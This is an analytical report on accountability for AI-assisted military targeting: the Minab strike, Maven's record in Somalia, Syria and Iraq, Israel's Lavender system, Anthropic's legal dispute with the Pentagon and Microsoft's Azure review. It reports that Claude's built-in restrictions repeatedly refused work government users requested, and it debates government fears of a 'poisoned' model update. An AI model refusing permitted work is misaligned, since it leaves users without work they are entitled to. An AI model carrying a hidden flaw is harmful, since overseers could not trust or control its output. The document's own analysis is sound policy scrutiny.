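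The delay is unusual. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for an arms agency. The CIA's director answered questions from a congressional committee that year. He blamed poor database maintenance by overstretched staff, and the committee could press him on that explanation. Unnamed officials now give a similar explanation for Minab.

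Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) judged that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely because planners seem not to have known about the school. It suggested that a military court could instead try someone for dereliction of duty, which requires only that the person knew of a duty and negligently failed to carry it out. That analysis predates the reports of bypassed warnings, which strengthen the case against whoever bypassed them. But the offence applies only to members of the armed forces, so a civilian analyst who kept confirming the entry could not be charged with it.

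The UN's human rights chief and several of its independent experts have called for an independent investigation. UN investigators could establish what the building was and who died there, if Iran let them in. They could not make the DIA hand over the history of a database entry, so they would probably learn little about the first four links in the table.

### The staff who would have looked

The Pentagon had already cut staff at the office most likely to investigate a case like Minab. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that this office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Defence officials told Turse that the remaining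 staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told AP that the cuts ended its work on updating no-strike lists. This does not show that the cuts caused the strike. The wrong label was already several years old when the centre opened in 2023, and nobody can tell whether its staff would have checked a school in Minab by February 2026. Bryant has reason to be critical of the department, but the staffing figures come from an internal Pentagon report. Losing the records database will do more lasting damage to accountability, because later investigators will find it harder to tell whether a mistake resembles earlier ones.

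### Before and after Maven in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence in Somalia, where Maven's models arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years on either side of the models' arrival. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

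| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the higher number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be chance, because there were so few strikes.

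American policy also changed in 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI. The new rules also applied during the last months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old policy from the new one.

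The number of civilian deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia. Airwars counts reported deaths, so its count can include errors and miss deaths that nobody reported.

The headline of The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is accurate about the timing, but it suggests that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot support. The article concedes that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The analysis does count against the claim that Maven demonstrably spared civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told the journalists that the technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no figures. The Pentagon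 could test whether AI raised or lowered civilian deaths by marking each strike in which a model found or ranked the target, then comparing these with other strikes under the same rules.

### A vehicle in Syria and a student in Iraq

Shabibi's investigation also describes one strike in which a model was reportedly used. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was driving home with two friends. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as Barakat's. Both of Barakat's friends died, and he lost his right arm.

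If this account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and a component audit would have counted the detection as a success. The model could not identify who was inside, and people had to judge that during a raid. Manson reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. A commander who knew this might have treated the alert with more caution, but the published accounts do not show whether the commander did know.

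The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, and never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026. Until then, neither Barakat nor the journalists who took up his case knew to ask about an AI model. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in an automatically compiled register of incidents, names Palantir as the developer. The published accounts do not support this, because many companies supplied vision models to the project and the accounts do not identify whose model found the vehicle.

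The use of AI became public much sooner in one case in Iraq. In February 2024, the month of a series of American air strikes there, Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the military's first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The public still does not know whether a model picked out the site where al-Rawi was, or how an analyst checked it.

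### Testimony about Lavender

The best-known evidence about people checking AI-generated targets comes from Israel and has a different weakness. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender system scored people on how likely they were to be militants. At one stage it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

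According to these officers, the army began to rely widely on Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system right 90 per cent of the time. Reviewers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could check all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

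The sample resembles an outcome audit, and it shows that an army can measure a very high error rate and still accept it. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, though if the sample contained 300 names, the real number could plausibly be anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. The officers said some of the errors occurred because Lavender flagged men who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The base's matching model made the first of these mistakes with the electrician.

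The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two sides disagree partly about words, since a database that combines sources and a model that scores people can be parts of one decision-support system. Their disagreement about the checks is factual. The officers described their own work in the first weeks of the war, and practice may have differed in other units or later. The military described what its rules required, but reviewers could have ignored those rules under pressure. Testimony from six people cannot establish how often that happened, and it does not link any named victim's death to a particular score.

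If the system logged when reviewers opened and approved each name, those records would show how long each review took. The Israeli military could release the range of review times without identifying a target or a source. A typical time of half an hour would cast serious doubt on the officers' account. If the typical time was 20 seconds, most reviewers could not have carried out the independent examination that the rules required.

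## What disputes between suppliers and governments show

The Israeli military could release Lavender's review times because it ran the system itself. The Pentagon would find it harder to produce a complete record for Maven, because private companies supply the models, connect them to the data and run the computers. Some suppliers have recently been in disputes with governments over what they may know about how their products are used and which uses they may forbid. Court papers from one dispute describe the supply chain in unusual detail.

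### The parties behind a Maven summary

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote the summaries that Central Command planners requested from Maven. Much of what outsiders know about Claude's role comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Once Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov, a version built for national security users, the company could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to evidence the government did not rebut. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

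Cloud companies hosted Claude, and both they and the Pentagon tested each new version before anyone used it. Palantir's software connected the model to Maven's data. CSIS calls Palantir the prime software integrator for the platform, although ECS Federal did that job for the wider project in the years Probasco studied.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it says about responsibility |
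|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker (Anthropic, until 2026) | Feedback that the Pentagon passes on | The next model, before delivery | It advises where the model is unreliable; the Pentagon makes military decisions |
| Cloud host | Accounts, computing use, results of its own tests | Whether the service runs | Little in public about Maven |
| Integrator (Palantir) | The software's design; how much live data its staff see is not public | Screens, ranking tools, links between components | The military answers for how it uses the output |
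| Pentagon office (CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office) | Contracts and test results | Suppliers, licences, approved models | The Pentagon would not tell the BBC who would answer for a failure |
| Command (Central Command) | The map, the targets, the summaries | The pace, and who must check what | Its commander credits AI with faster, smarter decisions; no named officer has answered for Minab |

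Nobody in the table appears to see both how Anthropic trained the model and how an officer used its summary, so an investigator would have to question at least two organisations and combine their records.

The Pentagon office overseeing Maven has also changed several times. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 gave the CDAO sole oversight of the platform and made it a programme of record, an approved programme with its own place in the budget. In the same memo, Feinberg told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to consider moving Maven again, to a possible new office for joint command and control. The budget entry helps accountability because Congress can question it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. But the memo came nine days after the Minab strike, so anyone asking how Maven handled target data that morning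 may have to question an office that has since handed over the work.

### Palantir's answer

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, described Maven as a "support tool" in a 2026 BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished, and said that responsibility for using its output must always remain "with the military organisation". When the BBC asked about commanders who, short of time, might order their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's suggestions, Mosley said that customers decide who makes which decision and that this is "not our role".

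He is right that a software company should not choose who may approve an air strike, because armed forces answer to elected governments and Palantir does not. The company also cannot make a commander allow ten minutes for a check he wants done in ten seconds.

Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that putting speed and scale first leaves very little time to verify targets. She added that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to rely on it. Mosley regards the faster pace as a consequence of greater efficiency. But if Maven saves an analyst 40 minutes on a target, she can use them to find another target or to examine this one more closely. Her commander makes that choice, which supports Mosley, but the design of the screen makes one option easier. The screen can show or hide an image's age, and it can let an officer approve a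 target before opening the evidence or dismiss a warning without giving a name.

The integrator at least helps settle these details, months before a strike. Palantir's position therefore applies better to the approval of a strike than to the display the officer relied on. In the warehouse example, both the company that built the interface and the office that accepted it would owe an explanation.

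In November 2026, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that the company had a new focus on civilian protection and linked it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. This focus is hard to reconcile with Mosley's position, because if the software's design can be credited with sparing civilians, it can also be partly to blame for their deaths. Palantir could support the claim that its software spares civilians with figures, such as how often a warning in Maven led a planner to abandon a target, if the Pentagon let it publish them.

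### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic wanted some control over how the military used its model. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to replace all these limits with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

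Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

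Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, although the second implied that it was essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The war with Iran began the next day, and the Pentagon reportedly used Claude in it through Maven.

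The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo, dated 2 March, by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The Pentagon let the same official negotiate with Anthropic and judge whether it was a threat.

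### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that it covers secret acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

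On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The ruling applies a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions. It also held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough.

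The different wording probably explains part of the disagreement, since a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is easier to describe as someone who manipulates a product than as an enemy saboteur. The judges also emphasized different facts. Lin focused on Anthropic's inability to alter a model once the Pentagon had it, and the D.C. Circuit on what the company builds into the model before delivery.

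Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

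In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, while the petition was pending, that the full court would probably take the case. He relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have acted by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands.

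### Influence without a view of use

The government's security argument is that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks. According to the appeals court, these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing work that government users requested. A disagreement then arose over whether Anthropic's terms covered a military operation abroad that was still under way. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, calls the Pentagon's doubt "operational uncertainty" and blames it on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

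Part of this argument is convincing. A headquarters that discovers during a battle that its model will not summarise a certain kind of file has a serious problem, even if its contract permits the task. Testing cannot rule out every such refusal. By the rule of three, the refusal rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 after 3,000 test prompts without a refusal, and tests may never trigger a restriction that applies only in a rare situation.

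Other parts are weaker. The refusals that Lin examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, the risk of a hidden flaw is a reason to test every supplier's models and keep a second one ready, not to exclude Anthropic in particular.

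Anthropic's own position has a different weakness, because its two limits were promises by the customer that the company could not check. It could not see prompts or risk scores, so if an agency had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or a newspaper.

Anthropic could still ask about the use of its model, but the government held one such question against it. An Anthropic executive apparently questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software company that works for the Pentagon. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted that the model could do the job or that the operation was lawful. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody identified any attempt to stop the use. Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat.

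If a question asked during a military operation can help get a supplier excluded from defence work, suppliers will ask fewer questions. Such questions may well alarm the people running the operation, but some are useful, such as whether anyone is relying on a model for a task it does badly. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed already tended to leave such matters to the customer.

Hegseth's complaint about a veto also deserves an answer, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the US military may do. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it wanted an exception to the limits. That arrangement would be unworkable in a war. But permitting "any lawful use" does not provide oversight either, because somebody still has to check that a use is lawful. The court's account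 of the negotiations mentions no proposal for an independent inspector to do this. An inspector general could have read the risk scores, examined the prompts behind the highest ones and reported only whether the Pentagon had kept its promise. This would have checked compliance with Anthropic's terms without showing the company any classified prompts.

### What Microsoft could establish

Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2025 but had more power to act. That August, The Guardian, with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In May, Microsoft had published a review that found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza, but the company had admitted that it cannot see how customers use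 its software on their own servers.

Microsoft ordered a second review, supervised by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers worked from the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in such investigations. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, citing the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

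Records like these can show how much data a customer stores, where it stores it and which services it buys. The Guardian reported that the Israeli military data on the Dutch servers amounted to 11,500 terabytes, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. A bill for that much storage would look the same whether the files were phone calls or drone video. Microsoft could not establish from its business records whose calls the unit had kept, or whether any recording had helped to choose a target. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had used information that Microsoft could not access.

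Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It had accepted that it could enforce its terms without proving every allegation. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings, and the evidence they held, out of the Netherlands. According to The Guardian, it did so within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The people recorded received no account of what the unit had done with the recordings.

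Microsoft's decision partly supports the Pentagon's fear, because it shows that a host can switch off a service an army relies on. Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. The Microsoft case also shows how much a supplier's enforcement can depend on outsiders, since journalists prompted the second review and had better evidence than the company. An armed force that wants to avoid sudden disconnection and still reassure its suppliers would do better to agree with them in advance on who may inspect its use of the service and how much notice a host must give before cutting it off.

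### Contract terms an auditor would need

A contract must settle who owns the logs, as the Claude Gov risk scores show. The tool recorded the scores and Anthropic could not read them, but the court did not say in its ruling whether anyone at the Pentagon did. A contract could give the government ownership of every log, including those on a supplier's servers, and require the supplier to deliver them in a documented format. It could also name the office that reviews the logs and set how long that office must keep them. Without such terms, the integrator might hold the prompts while the cloud host holds the records of computing use, and each could delete its records on a different schedule.

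**Access for inspectors.** Standard federal contract clauses have long let GAO examine a contractor's records about a contract, but the usual commercial clause does not require the contractor to create records it would not otherwise keep. If Palantir did not record which model wrote a summary, even an inspector with full access could not learn this from the records. The right of access also has to cover subcontractors. Claude came to Maven through Palantir, so a clause that bound only Palantir might not have let an inspector question the people who trained the model. Microsoft's reviewers worked for Microsoft, but a government contract could let the customer's inspector general choose the reviewers.

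**Notice of changes.** Anthropic had to deliver a complete new model to update Claude Gov, instead of changing it bit by bit as companies do with ordinary software. The Pentagon then tested the new model. This makes versions easy to tell apart, and much of the government's worry about a poisoned update depends on whether those tests are good enough. But a summary can change while the model stays the same, if the integrator rewrites the standing instructions, connects a new database or drops a field. The supplier should have to announce these changes as well as new models, early enough for the buyer to rerun its test files.

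Michael, quoted by CSIS, said in 2026 that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI and would never be again. His department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, and by October Palantir's technology chief said that Claude was gone from Maven. The Pentagon had therefore taken about seven months to replace a model during a war.

Palantir itself would probably be much harder to replace, because its software holds the connections between sources and the rules for matching records. The government has also shown little sign of wanting alternatives. The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* describes a draft memo from August 2026 in which Feinberg told officials to buy up to $243.9 million of services from the company without a competition. The draft cited none of the legal grounds for skipping a competition. An official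 called such memos standard practice with many suppliers, and this one concerned delays in making and maintaining munitions and vehicles, not Maven. But roughly half of the $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations Palantir has received since 2024 came through contracts on which nobody else bid. A government that cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers is in a poor position to demand logs or access for inspectors. The Pentagon could strengthen its position by requiring Palantir to export Maven's data, matching rules and lineage records once a year, and by paying another company to test whether it can load them.

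Replacing a component can also destroy evidence. The Pentagon's order covered all its systems and networks, so it may have removed the copies of Claude that wrote summaries in the first weeks of the Iran war. Because a delivered model does not change, an investigator could run the same prompts years later on a sealed copy kept on a disconnected computer. The contract should require the buyer to keep that copy for as long as anyone can open an inquiry, even if the buyer and supplier are in litigation with each other.
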